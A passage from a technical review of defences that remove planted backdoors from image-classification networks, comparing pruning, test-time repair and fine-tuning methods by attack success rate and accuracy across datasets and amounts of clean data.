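| Test | No defence | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | DeepInspect | ShapPruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10: ACC | 86.51 | 27.27 | 82.48 | 48.35 | 83.04 |
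| BadNets, CIFAR-10: ASR | 100.00 | 0.00 | 56.71 | 30.26 | 0.90 |
| BadNets, CIFAR-100: ACC | 62.08 | 35.39 (doubtful) | 47.12 | 53.76 | 59.51 |
| BadNets, CIFAR-100: ASR | 99.98 | 10.19 (doubtful) | 27.82 | 81.44 | 0.89 |
| Trojan, traffic signs: ACC | 97.08 | 22.49 | 95.17 | 84.43 | 96.21 |
| Trojan, traffic signs: ASR | 92.06 | 71.32 | 2.82 | 33.24 | 0.14 |

The fine-pruning figures for CIFAR-100 are doubtful because they repeat those for CIFAR-10 in the test with one image per class.

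ShapPruning brought ASR below 1% in all three tests and lowered ACC by 0.9 to 3.5 points. The Trojan network started with the same ACC and ASR as the network in the test with real images, where pruning with 43 clean images gave an ACC of 96.03% and an ASR of 0.98%. Pruning with recovered images did slightly better, perhaps because only the version without clean data also scores neurons for ACC. If so, a defender with a few real images should also score neurons for ACC.

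Both attacks use a fixed patch, which the trigger search handles well. In the 2024 tests, ShapPruning had no effect on Blend, SIG or the low-frequency attack, and replacing the clean images with artificial ones would not help the search find those triggers.

### Whether poisoning changes the stored statistics

Image recovery assumes that the stored means and variances describe clean images. Guan and colleagues justify this by saying that an attacker poisons too little of the training data to affect these statistics. Batch-normalisation pruning instead assumes that poisoning does change the statistics of backdoor channels, and uses that change to find them.

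Both methods can work if the trigger causes a large change in a few channels and a negligible change in the rest. Guan and colleagues estimated that under 1% of the network's neurons are infected. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) measured the trigger-activated change of every channel in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the others.

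A rough calculation shows how this could reconcile the two methods. Suppose a layer has 500 channels, five of them like the backdoor channel in the earlier example, whose stored variance is 5.75 at a poisoning rate of 5%, compared with 1 on clean images. If div is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice, real clean images would have a mismatch of about 0.5 in each backdoor channel, or 2.4 in total, and almost none elsewhere. Unrealistic images with a mismatch of 0.1 in each of the other 495 channels would have a total mismatch of about 50. Making the images realistic therefore reduces the total mismatch far more than imitating the five distorted channels does. Batch-normalisation pruning assesses each channel separately, so the same five channels stand out.

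The distorted channels still have some influence on the recovered images. Some of the images must activate these channels to match their stored variance, so they must contain something like the trigger. The classification term should push these traces into images of the target class, because the model would misclassify any other image that contained the trigger. ASR excludes images of the target class, so the damage is probably small.

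The published experiments, however, barely test this assumption. The BadNets attacks poisoned 1% of the training images, which in the example would raise the stored variance only to about 2. For the Trojan attack, Guan and colleagues retrained only the fully connected layers to add the backdoor, so the statistics of the convolutional layers may not have changed. A higher poisoning rate, or a trigger that affects many channels, could make the recovered images worse.

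If an attacker refreshed the stored averages with clean images to evade batch-normalisation pruning, the recovered images would improve. Merging the normalisation into the neighbouring weights, a common way to speed up a finished network, would remove the statistics that both methods use and leave a defender with only the weights.

### Pruning from the weights alone

Zheng and colleagues introduced channel Lipschitz pruning in 2022. A small trigger has a large effect, so some channel in the network must turn a small change in the image into a large change in its output. The method therefore estimates how strongly each channel can react when the image changes, whereas ANP perturbs the neurons themselves.

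The Lipschitz constant of a function *g* is the smallest number *K* for which

‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *K* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. It is the largest factor by which the function can amplify a difference. Calculating it exactly for a channel deep in a network is impractical, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel *k* of layer *l*:

Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖*w*ₖ‖ · ‖*W*₁‖ · ‖*W*₂‖ · … · ‖*W*ₗ₋₁‖

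Here *w*ₖ contains the channel's own weights and *W*₁ to *W*ₗ₋₁ are the weight matrices of the layers before it. The norm ‖*W*‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU adds no factor, because it never increases the difference between two inputs.

If two earlier layers have norms of 2 and 1.5, a channel with a norm of 1 can amplify a change in the image by a factor of at most 3, and a channel with a norm of 3 by at most 9. The earlier layers contribute the same factor to every channel in a layer, so the defender only has to compare the channels' own norms. For a convolutional channel, Zheng and colleagues first merge the batch normalisation into the filter's weights, then arrange the weights as a matrix and use its spectral norm to approximate the channel's norm.

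They prune every channel whose norm exceeds

mean + *u* · standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the norms within the layer. They set *u* to 3 on CIFAR-10 and to 5 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

For example, a layer might have 64 channels, two with a norm of 3.0 and the other 62 split evenly between 0.9 and 1.1. The mean is 1.06 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so with *u* = 3 the cut-off is 2.15 and the rule removes the two outliers. If eight channels had a norm of 3.0 instead, the mean would rise to 1.25 and the standard deviation to 0.67. The cut-off would then be 3.25, and the rule would keep all eight. With *u* = 3, the rule can't remove a group of equally large outliers that makes up a tenth or more of a layer. The method therefore depends on the backdoor using only a few channels in each layer.

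The bound also describes a channel's worst case, which a real trigger may not come close to. Zheng and colleagues support the link between the bound and the trigger-activated change with measurements on the BadNets network, where channels that were high in one were usually high in the other.

In the main tests on ResNet-18, the average attack success rate (ASR) over seven attacks fell from 98.7% to 2.8% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy (ACC) fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, average ASR fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and ACC from 63.4% to 62.4%. The input-aware attack had the highest remaining ASR, about 9% to 10% on both datasets. The method took 2.87 seconds on a CPU, while the methods that use clean data took between 12 and 26 seconds on a GPU.

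The paper also reports a higher ASR for ANP on CIFAR-10, an average of 18.2% with 500 clean images. But three of ANP's seven rows are identical to those of neural attention distillation, a retraining method, so the comparison is unreliable. In the test of different poisoning rates, the 1% and 10% labels seem to be swapped, because the row marked 1% repeats the main results, which used 10%. Correcting the labels makes the figures agree with the text, which reports an ASR of about 10% after pruning for the clean-label attack at a 1% poisoning rate.

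Choosing *u* is the main difficulty. Against Blend, any value from 3 to 5 worked about equally well, but the usable range was much narrower for the clean-label attack. The best value also depends on the architecture. For VGG-16 it was about 9, which did not work on the other networks. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4 as a general setting, but a defender without data cannot check whether it suits their network.

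Later work has been more critical of channel Lipschitz pruning. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) calls its assumptions about which neurons carry the backdoor unreliable. In *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024), Lin, Liu and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 75% on CIFAR-10 after pruning with this method.

### Unlearning random noise

Lin and colleagues propose a different way to score neurons without data. The defender generates images of random noise, gives them random labels, and trains a copy of the network for 20 steps to raise its loss on them. A neuron's score is the sum of the absolute changes in its weights. Lin and colleagues found that neurons that change a lot when the network unlearns noise also tend to change a lot when it unlearns images with the real trigger. The defender therefore prunes the original network's highest-scoring neurons.

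Pruning alone removed the backdoors but substantially reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it cut the ASR of BadNets to 1.6% and that of Blend to 4.7%, while ACC fell to 85.0% and 69.1%, respectively. A defender with clean data would fine-tune the pruned network to recover accuracy. Lin and colleagues instead combine it with the original network.

Averaging the weights of the pruned and original networks brings back much of the backdoor, with an ASR of 81% for BadNets. The method therefore first rearranges the pruned network's weights by optimal transport, a mathematical technique that moves quantities from one arrangement to another with the smallest total penalty. The penalty is small for moves between similar neurons, and positions with high unlearning scores receive the most weight. This fills the gaps left by pruning with weights from neurons that the defender kept. Averaging then dilutes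 whatever the original network contributes to the backdoor. The combined network had an ACC of 90.1% and an ASR of 1.1% for BadNets, and 92.0% and 1.6% for Blend.

Lin and colleagues ran 16 tests with seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They counted a defence as successful if ASR ended below 20% and ACC fell by less than 10%. Their method succeeded in all 16 tests and ANP in 10, even though ANP was given 5% of the clean training data. The criterion is generous, though. On CIFAR-10, their method lost 3.7 points of ACC on average and left an average ASR of 5.8%, with about 10% for three of the seven attacks.

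This defence's settings seem easier to choose blindly than the cut-off in channel Lipschitz pruning. On a BadNets network, it worked when the defender pruned 5% to 25% of the neurons and gave the rearranged network a weight of 0.4 to 0.8 in the average. These ranges may be narrower for other attacks.

### Repairing a network with the inputs it receives

Once the network is in use, an attacker has to send it images with the trigger to exploit the backdoor. The test-time repair method of Guan, Liang and He uses these images to repair the network. In the main tests, the defender has 100 unlabelled images. Ten of them carry the trigger, but the defender doesn't know which ones.

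To find them, the defender takes each image in turn and temporarily prunes the neurons it activates most, sparing those whose Shapley values show that they matter to the batch as a whole. The image's score is the share of the batch whose predicted class changes:

score = (1/*n*) · (number of images whose prediction changes)

Suppose pruning the neurons for an ordinary image changes five predictions, so the image scores 0.05. Pruning the neurons for a triggered image also disables the backdoor. If this changes the predictions of all ten triggered images in addition to those five, the score is 0.15. The defender treats the six highest-scoring images as triggered.

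The method then estimates each neuron's Shapley value for ASR on the six images and for ACC on the whole batch, using 40 orders of removal. Since the images have no labels, it uses the original network's predictions instead. For ACC, it averages the absolute size of each contribution:

average over orders of | *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) |

The score averages absolute changes because a neuron that raises ACC by 4 points in half of the orders and lowers it by 4 in the other half would otherwise score 0 and look dispensable, instead of scoring 4. The defender prunes neurons with high scores for ASR and low scores for ACC, and does not fine-tune afterwards, because even a few undetected triggered images in the fine-tuning data could preserve the backdoor.

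On CIFAR-10, average ASR over seven attacks fell from 88.2% to 2.3%, and ACC fell from 92.3% to 89.7%. ShapPruning failed to remove three of these attacks from networks with the same starting ACC and ASR. The table gives the ASR after each defence.

| Attack | ShapPruning, with a reconstructed trigger | Test-time repair, with detected images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.44% | 2.51% |
| Blend | 95.52% | 2.24% |
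| SIG | 96.66% | 2.77% |
| Low-frequency | 89.36% | 2.72% |
| WaNet | 1.70% | 0.78% |

Shapley values identified the right neurons once the defender had images with the real trigger. This is good evidence that inaccurate triggers caused ShapPruning's failures, as Guan, Liang and He believe. The methods also differ in how they use ACC, but that alone would hardly reduce the ASR from 96% to below 3%.

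Detecting triggered images and ranking neurons by Shapley value both matter. When Guan, Liang and He picked images at random to treat as triggered, average ASR stayed at 65.2%. When they kept the detection but ranked neurons by activation instead, average ASR was 16.4%, and ASR for BadNets was 51.5%. They also tried TeCo, an existing detector that corrupts each image in several ways and compares how much corruption of each kind it takes to change the prediction. TeCo worked about as well as the new detector on a ResNet but did little better than guessing on VGG-19, where repair with TeCo left an average ASR of 65.6%, compared with 2.6% with the new detector.

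Batch size made little difference. On VGG-19, average ASR was 2.6% with 50 images and 2.1% with 200. Rare triggers are harder to handle. If only one image in 100 carries the trigger, disabling the backdoor changes one extra prediction, and the scores in the example would be 0.05 and 0.06. For this case, Guan, Liang and He pooled 20 batches and combined both detectors. Average ASR then fell to 5.7%, but ACC dropped by almost eight points.

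The defender also has to wait for an attack, so the first triggered images get through. If the traffic contains no triggers, the method will still pick out six images and prune neurons based on them. In the test with random images, ACC fell by 8.6 points on average, which suggests how much accuracy this pruning could lose.

### Data-free defences from 2025 and 2026

*From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight defences that need no clean data against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. The newest pruning method tested was LPP, a 2025 revision of channel Lipschitz pruning. It left an average ASR of 28.8%, compared with 34.6% for the original, but ASR stayed at 15% or higher for six of the attacks. LPP had almost no effect on SIG, which kept an ASR of 93.2%. Refine, a 2025 method that alters the inputs instead of the weights, left an average ASR of 14.3%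 but lowered ACC by 5.1 points. The comparison did not include Lin and colleagues' method.

The strongest result came from PRISM, which Xu and colleagues introduce in the same paper. Average ASR was 0.8%, and ACC rose from 92.0% to 93.2%. PRISM leaves the backdoor in place and passes every input both to the suspect network and to CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text. If CLIP scores the network's answer unusually low compared with the best alternative, PRISM uses CLIP's answer instead. It uses the inputs it has already accepted to set the threshold for each class and to learn what each class looks like.

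Much of this success on CIFAR-10 comes from CLIP itself, which on its own classifies 86.7% of the clean images correctly and has an ASR of 0.4%. The German traffic signs are a harder test, because CLIP classifies only 25% of them correctly. PRISM still kept ASR below 7% against three attacks on this dataset, while ACC fell by between 0.7 and 5.9 points.

PRISM leaves the backdoor in the network, so it has to stay in place for as long as the network is in use. It also fails if the attacker can mislead CLIP. Writing the target class's name across the image raised ASR from 1.3% to 15.6%, and using a CLIP model backdoored with the same trigger and target label as the suspect network raised it to 100%.

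## How much clean data each method needs

A defender with only a few clean images can make only a rough estimate of how much a repair has lowered accuracy. With ten images, one extra mistake lowers the measured ACC by ten points. The defender usually also has to use the same images to choose which neurons to prune and to do any fine-tuning, so a method that works with 500 images may fail with 50.

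### The developers' own tests

Wu and Wang repeated their main test of adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which used 500 clean images, with 5,000 and with 50. The table shows ACC and then ASR, in per cent, averaged over their six attacks. Before any defence, the average ACC was 94.0 and the average ASR was 97.6.

| Defence | 5,000 images | 500 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | 87.1 / 2.1 | 90.5 / 12.4 | 88.9 / 43.6 |
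| Fine-tuning, rate 0.02 | 85.3 / 1.7 | 87.0 / 3.0 | 79.5 / 24.2 |
| Fine-pruning | 86.7 / 2.2 | 92.0 / 21.3 | 90.4 / 34.2 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 88.3 / 8.8 | 86.3 / 16.3 | 81.1 / 32.8 |
| ANP | 93.5 / 1.9 | 92.5 / 1.2 | 87.5 / 2.1 |

With 5,000 clean images, fine-tuning and fine-pruning removed the backdoors about as well as ANP but lost much more accuracy. With 50 images, only ANP kept the average attack success rate low. It lost 6.5 points of accuracy, up from 0.5 points with 5,000 images.

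Wu and Wang state that ANP always lowered ASR below 5%, even with 50 images. But their result for Blend is 5.70%, with a standard deviation of 8.87 points over five runs. Since ASR cannot be negative, at least one of those runs ended above 15%. The BadNets result with 50 images may be a copying error, because its mean and standard deviation are the same as with 500 images.

Fine-tuning at the lower rate and fine-pruning both kept more accuracy with 500 images than with 5,000. Wu and Wang suggest that a network can easily fit 500 images while keeping most of its original accuracy. If the weights barely change, the backdoor is also more likely to survive, though this depends on the attack. With 50 images, fine-tuning at the lower rate cut the ASR of the all-to-one input-aware attack to 1.24% but left Blend's at 100%.

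Guan and colleagues tested ShapPruning on CIFAR-10 with 1, 50 and 300 images per class, or 10, 500 and 3,000 in total. More data helped only a little. ASR had little room to improve, since ten images had already cut it to 0.06% in their main CIFAR-10 test, which used BadNets.

Fine-pruning was much less stable with one image per class, and its ASR fluctuated widely as pruning went on. Guan and colleagues explain that so few images leave many ordinary neurons inactive, which makes them look like backdoor neurons. ShapPruning avoids this problem by adding the reconstructed trigger to every image, so even ten images activate the backdoor neurons repeatedly if the trigger is accurate enough. Extra clean images may not make up for an inaccurate trigger.

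The developers of adversarial weight masking (AWM) also tested it with as few as one image per class. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) reports that AWM's developers found ANP ineffective with fewer than 100 images, though only on CIFAR-10. This conflicts with Wu and Wang's results for 50 images on the same dataset.

### An independent comparison of 16 defences

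Dunnett and colleagues compared 16 existing defences, none of them their own, against eight attacks. They used four network architectures, three poisoning rates and three datasets: CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet. This gave 288 combinations. They tested the defences on these with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class, and repeated each test with ten random selections of images. The comparison took 122,236 experiments.

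The number of images per class can be misleading when datasets have different numbers of classes. Two images per class is 20 images in total for CIFAR-10, 86 for the traffic signs and 400 for Tiny ImageNet.

Dunnett and colleagues used default or published settings instead of tuning each defence. They point out that tuning on clean images can only reduce the loss of accuracy and uses up images needed for the repair.

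Besides ASR, they measured two relative losses:

accuracy loss = (ACC before − ACC after) / ACC before

recovery loss = (ACC before − RA after) / ACC before

Recovery accuracy (RA) is the share of triggered images that the repaired network assigns to their true class. If a network's ACC falls from 90% to 81% after repair and its RA is 63%, its accuracy loss is 10% and its recovery loss is 30%, both relative to the starting ACC.

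No pruning method had a better median result across all settings than fine-pruning (2018). ANP, batch-normalisation pruning, channel Lipschitz pruning and the neural polarizer came close. The neural polarizer adds a layer that weakens suspicious channels instead of removing them. AWM and reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) preserved accuracy well but left a high median ASR, and ANP did better than both.

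Two of the fine-tuning methods, FT-SAM and SAU, had a lower and less variable ASR than ordinary fine-tuning, but lost some accuracy. FT-SAM trains the network to keep classifying clean images correctly while its weights are perturbed. SAU searches for altered images that fool the original and the repaired network in the same way, then trains the repaired network to classify them correctly.

The pruning methods did better when data was scarce. As the number of images fell from 100 to 2 per class, the accuracy losses of ANP and batch-normalisation pruning stayed roughly constant, although ANP's median ASR rose. The neural polarizer lost more accuracy. FT-SAM and neural attention distillation, another fine-tuning method, lost much more accuracy and recovered fewer triggered images. The effect on SAU was smaller.

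Dunnett and colleagues attribute the losses in fine-tuning to overfitting. Fine-tuning can change every weight in the network to fit a few images, whereas pruning can only remove neurons. This supports Wu and Wang's view that ANP needs little data because it has few masks to learn.

Fine-pruning, batch-normalisation pruning and channel Lipschitz pruning all had low median ASRs, but each left a high ASR in a substantial number of tests. Blend and SSBA, which hides a different faint trigger in each image, were the hardest attacks to remove. ANP left a higher ASR on MobileNet and on the harder datasets. A defender therefore can't rely on a median result without knowing whether their network and the attack resemble the easier cases.

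### Tests with between 10 and 1,000 images

*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study by the same group, gives exact figures for some of these methods. It tested them against BadNets, Blend, the low-frequency attack and BPP, which slightly reduces the range of colours in an image. The table shows ACC and then ASR, in per cent, averaged over these attacks on CIFAR-10 with a variant of ResNet-18. Before any defence, ACC averaged 92.5 and ASR averaged 98.4.

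| Defence | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 78.8 / 52.8 | 89.3 / 53.4 | 91.9 / 43.9 |
| Fine-pruning | 83.0 / 27.2 | 88.6 / 28.8 | 91.9 / 24.5 |
| FT-SAM | 47.2 / 5.6 | 81.8 / 3.7 | 91.6 / 5.3 |
| ANP | 85.6 / 21.4 | 85.4 / 3.6 | 86.0 / 1.0 |
| Gradient-based pruning | 88.6 / 32.5 | 90.3 / 16.6 | 90.8 / 14.0 |

The choice between ANP and FT-SAM depends on how much clean data the defender has. FT-SAM kept the attack success rate (ASR) low with every amount tested, but with 20 images it cut accuracy almost in half. With 100 images, the two methods left nearly the same ASR, and ANP kept more accuracy. With 1,000 images, FT-SAM kept over five points more accuracy, but ANP left a lower ASR.

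With 20 images, ANP left an ASR of about 2% for BadNets and BPP, but 47% for Blend and 34% for the low-frequency attack. The standard deviations for the last two were 24 and 31 points over five selections of images, so the outcome depended heavily on which images the defender had. Ten of the 20 images were used only for validation, which left ten for learning the masks.

A network with a low ASR can still misclassify triggered images. With 1,000 images, ANP lowered the ASR of Blend to 3.6%, but the network classified only 60% of triggered images correctly (the recovery accuracy) and assigned the remaining 36% to other wrong classes.

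Gradient-based pruning, the group's own method, starts from images that carry the trigger but have their correct labels. The defender calculates the network's loss *L* on these images and gives each filter *f*, with *N* parameters, the score

‖∇*L* with respect to *f*‖₁ / *N*

Each filter's score is the average size of the gradient over its parameters. A large score means that small changes to the filter would strongly affect how the network classifies triggered images. The defender removes the filter with the highest score, recalculates the scores, and repeats. Pruning stops once accuracy falls below a chosen limit or the loss stops improving. The defender then fine-tunes the network on clean and triggered images.

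These results are weak evidence of how well the method would work for a defender who doesn't know the trigger, because Dunnett and colleagues gave the method the attacker's trigger on every clean image. Even with that information, BPP's attack success rate was 44% with 1,000 images.

In *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi (2023) gave the defender only ten CIFAR-10 images. They claim that ANP and AWM fail to locate backdoor neurons when data is limited, but their results on ResNet-18 are more mixed. Each cell gives ACC and then ASR, in per cent.

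| Attack | No defence | ANP | AWM | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.39 / 100 | 80.11 / 2.28 | 74.61 / 64.98 | 89.23 / 1.27 |
| Blend | 93.22 / 99.92 | 77.32 / 100 | 83.67 / 6.92 | 90.59 / 1.38 |
| Trojan | 93.22 / 99.90 | 68.96 / 8.92 | 75.54 / 9.34 | 86.19 / 4.67 |
| Clean-label | 93.78 / 99.94 | 88.30 / 89.76 | 72.65 / 75.26 | 90.31 / 2.28 |

ANP and AWM each reduced the attack success rate to below 10% for two of the four attacks, but with large losses of accuracy. Both failed against the clean-label attack. Against Blend, ANP lowered accuracy by 16 points without removing any of the backdoor.

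Hashemifar and colleagues' method gives each filter a suspiciousness score:

spectral norm · √[ saliency / (correlation · activation) ]

The spectral norm measures the filter's sensitivity to its input, as in channel Lipschitz pruning. Saliency is the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the filter's weights. Correlation measures how closely the filter's activity follows that of other filters in its layer, and activation is its average output size on clean images. A filter is therefore suspicious if its spectral norm and saliency are high but its correlation and activation are low. The defender prunes filters whose scores are more than μ standard deviations above the layer's average.

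Most of the method's success doesn't depend on the clean images. The spectral norm alone, which is calculated from the weights, lowered the average attack success rate to 6.5% and accuracy to 87.5%. With the full score, the attack success rate was 2.4% and accuracy was 89.1%.

The choice of μ is another weakness. Hashemifar and colleagues chose it by comparing ACC and ASR at different values, and the best value varied between attacks. They recommend a value between 3 and 4, but at 4 or above the method did not change the ACC or ASR of the BadNets and Blend networks, so a defender who chose 4 would have left both backdoors in place.

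### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement about ANP disappears when the results are sorted by attack. The table combines ASRs from three CIFAR-10 studies, all using ResNet-18 or a close variant.

| Clean images | BadNets | Blend | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28% | 100% | Hashemifar and colleagues |
| 20 | 2.38% | 47.13% | Dunnett and colleagues |
| 50 | 0.45% | 5.70% | Wu and Wang |
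| 100 | 0.10% | 12.36% | Dunnett and colleagues |
| 500 | 0.45% | 0.46% | Wu and Wang |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 3.59% | Dunnett and colleagues |
| 5,000 | 3.34% | 2.13% | Wu and Wang |

Ten images were enough to bring ASR close to 2% against BadNets, but ANP failed against Blend with 10 images and was unreliable with 20. That contrast between the two attacks is clear, but small differences between rows mean little because the share of training data poisoned ranged from 1% to 10% across studies.

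The studies also used different rules for how much to prune. Wu and Wang used a fixed mask threshold, and with less data ANP lost more accuracy while ASR stayed low. Dunnett and colleagues used the default settings of BackdoorBench, which let ANP lose up to 10% of the original accuracy. In their smaller study, average ACC stayed near 86% with any amount of data, but ASR was higher when there was less data. The same weakness in the masks can therefore appear as lost accuracy in one study and as a failure to remove the backdoor in another.

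Knowledge of the true ASR may also have influenced the settings. The 2025 version of BackdoorBench chose ANP's threshold by its ASR on the test set. Dunnett and colleagues modified the benchmark's code, and it is unclear whether their version used this rule. If it did, their results for ANP are too favourable. Hashemifar and colleagues tuned ANP and AWM to perform best against each attack, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the failures they found.

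Wu and Wang varied the amount of clean data only on ResNet-18. In the smaller study by Dunnett and colleagues, ANP, FT-SAM and gradient-based pruning all had difficulty removing backdoors from EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNet-V3 networks trained on traffic signs. The amount of clean data that works for ResNet-18 may be too small for these architectures.

The source of the clean images probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because these studies all took them from the same standard datasets as the networks' training data. A defender who has to collect new photographs might need more images than these results suggest, because the lighting, backgrounds or cameras may differ. The comparison of 16 defences left out BCU, a retraining method that can use unlabelled images from another dataset, because testing it fairly would have taken too much computation.

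More clean data doesn't guarantee success either. In tests by Guan, Liang and He and by Iwahana and colleagues, ANP used about 2,500 clean images but left a far higher average ASR than Wu and Wang reported with 50. Differences in attacks, training and settings can evidently matter more than having fifty times as much data.

### Results by amount of data

The table lists the main results for each amount of clean data, including tests where a method failed. Results are for CIFAR-10 unless the table names other datasets, and ASR is the average after the defence.

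| Clean data | Method | Tested on | ASR | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Channel Lipschitz pruning | 7 attacks | 2.8% | Zheng and colleagues |
| None | Channel Lipschitz pruning | 4 attacks | 72.6% | Dunnett and colleagues |
| None | ShapPruning with recovered images | BadNets and Trojan, on 3 datasets | Below 1% in each test | Guan and colleagues |
| None | Unlearning noise, then combining networks | 7 attacks | 5.8% | Lin and colleagues |
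| One image per class | ShapPruning | 5 attacks, on 4 datasets | Below 1% in each test | Guan and colleagues |
| One image per class | Suspiciousness score | 4 attacks | 2.4% | Hashemifar and colleagues |
| One image per class | AWM | 4 attacks | 39.1% | Hashemifar and colleagues |
| One image per class | ANP | 4 attacks | 50.2% | Hashemifar and colleagues |
| 50 images | ANP | 6 attacks | 2.1% | Wu and Wang |
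| 500 images | ANP | 6 attacks | 1.2% | Wu and Wang |
| 500 images | RNP | 12 attacks | 5.0% | Li and colleagues |
| 500 images | AWM | 5 attacks | 10.6%, counting images of the target class | AWM's developers |
| 1% of the training set | Logit-Margin Repulsion | 9 attacks | 0.5% | Yang and colleagues |
| 5% of the training set | Fine-tuning with reconstructed trigger-activated changes | 6 attacks | 2.4% | Iwahana and colleagues |
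| 5% of the training set | ANP | 5 attacks | 16.5% | Guan, Liang and He |
| 5% of the training set | ANP | 6 attacks | 49.3% | Iwahana and colleagues |

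## Fine-tuning after pruning and testing the result

After pruning, a defender can use the clean data to fine-tune the network, test it, or do both if there are enough images to split. Fine-tuning often recovers some of the accuracy lost to pruning. Testing whether the backdoor is gone is harder, because images without the trigger can only be used to measure how well the network does its ordinary task.

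### What fine-tuning restores

Pruning removes signals that later layers rely on. Suppose a later neuron adds twice the output of neuron A to the output of neuron B, and both A and B output 1 when the image shows a wheel. The total is 3, but it falls to 2 after the defender prunes B. Fine-tuning can restore the total by raising the weight on A from 2 to 3, because A also responds to wheels. If only B responded to wheels, the remaining neurons would have to relearn that feature from the defender's images.

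The amount of accuracy recovered by fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on the amount of clean data. In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues pruned a backdoor-free ResNet-18 with an ACC of 93.6%, then fine-tuned it on different shares of the training set. The table shows how many percentage points of ACC the model had still not recovered after fine-tuning.

| Share pruned | 1% of the data | 5% | 20% | 100% |
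|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.83 | 1.79 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 9.02 | 4.63 | 2.37 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 27.83 | 12.33 | 5.60 | 1.10 |

Fine-tuning can also undo the pruning. In their first version of fine-pruning, Xu and colleagues set the chosen channels to zero once and then trained the network normally, which gave those channels new weights. They now reset the channels to zero after every update. They also found that pruning the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 changed almost nothing, because a shortcut connection carries signals around that layer.

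### Combining pruning with gentle fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor without any pruning, but only if it changes the weights enough. Xu and colleagues compared several fine-tuning settings on 14 networks with BadNets backdoors, using 5% of the training set as clean data. They counted a backdoor as removed if ASR ended at 5% or less.

| Repair | Backdoors removed | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
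| Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | 0 of 14 | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning, rate 0.02 | 1 of 14 | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 | 14 of 14 | 1.8% |
| Pruning 20% of channels, then fine-tuning at 0.01 | 10 of 14 | 6.2% |
| Pruning 30% of channels, then fine-tuning at 0.01 | 14 of 14 | 1.6% |

At the lowest rate, fine-tuning never removed the backdoor by itself, but it did after the defender had pruned 30% of the channels. In a related test on eight networks, pruning followed by fine-tuning lowered ACC by 2.08 points, compared with 4.28 points for fine-tuning alone at the highest rate.

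A small clean set limits how far fine-tuning can safely go. ResNet-18 can fit 500 images perfectly by learning incidental details that distinguish them. Accuracy on new images may then fall while accuracy on those 500 stays at 100%, so the defender needs held-out images to detect the drop. A lower learning rate or fewer epochs reduces this overfitting, but also makes fine-tuning less likely to remove any part of the backdoor that pruning missed.

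ANP avoids this problem by leaving the remaining weights unchanged. Test-time repair also leaves them unchanged, but for a different reason, which is that its images may include undetected triggers. A defender with trusted images could reasonably prune first, measure ACC on held-out images, and fine-tune only if ACC has dropped too much.

### Stopping when accuracy falls

The usual stopping rule, as in fine-pruning, is to prune in ranked order until ACC has fallen by a set amount.

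Suppose a network has an ACC of 94% and the defender stops at 92%. The network has 20 backdoor neurons, which clean images don't use, and every ten ordinary neurons removed lower ACC by one point. The result depends on where the ranking puts the backdoor neurons:

| Position of backdoor neurons in the ranking | Ordinary neurons removed | Backdoor neurons removed | Final ACC | Final ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
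| First | 20 | 20 | 92% | 0% |
| Last | 20 | 0 | 92% | 100% |

The rule limits the loss of accuracy, but the final accuracy is the same whether the backdoor is gone or untouched. The number of neurons removed differs between the two cases, but the defender doesn't know what number to expect.

When Xu and colleagues limited ANP's accuracy loss to two points, it left the backdoor in most of the networks, and the attack success rate was still 96.5% in the worst case. Pruning a fixed 20% of the neurons instead removed the backdoor from five of eight networks but ruined two, and the average accuracy loss was 7.67 points.

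The measured drop in accuracy is also imprecise when there are few test images. With 500 images, a drop of two percentage points is a net loss of ten correct answers. If pruning spoils 15 answers and corrects 5, the standard error of the drop is about 0.9 points, so the defender could easily stop pruning too early or too late.

### Testing without the true trigger

Researchers can measure the attack success rate because they planted the backdoor and have its trigger. A defender has to use a substitute, either a trigger reconstructed from the suspect network or a known backdoor planted in another network.

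Testing a pruned network with a reconstructed trigger can miss a backdoor, because the attacker's real trigger may still send images to the target label when the reconstructed one no longer does. This happened when Wang and colleagues pruned a face-recognition network.

The results depend heavily on the quality of the search. When Xu and colleagues first ran Neural Cleanse, a mistake in their code kept the search from producing a pattern as bright as the real white patch, and the detector flagged only 9 of 14 backdoored networks. After they fixed it, the detector flagged all 14 and found the right target label each time, and the repair reduced ASR to 0.8% on average. But the corrected detector also flagged four of the 14 matching networks without backdoors, and repairing those lowered their ACC by about three points each.

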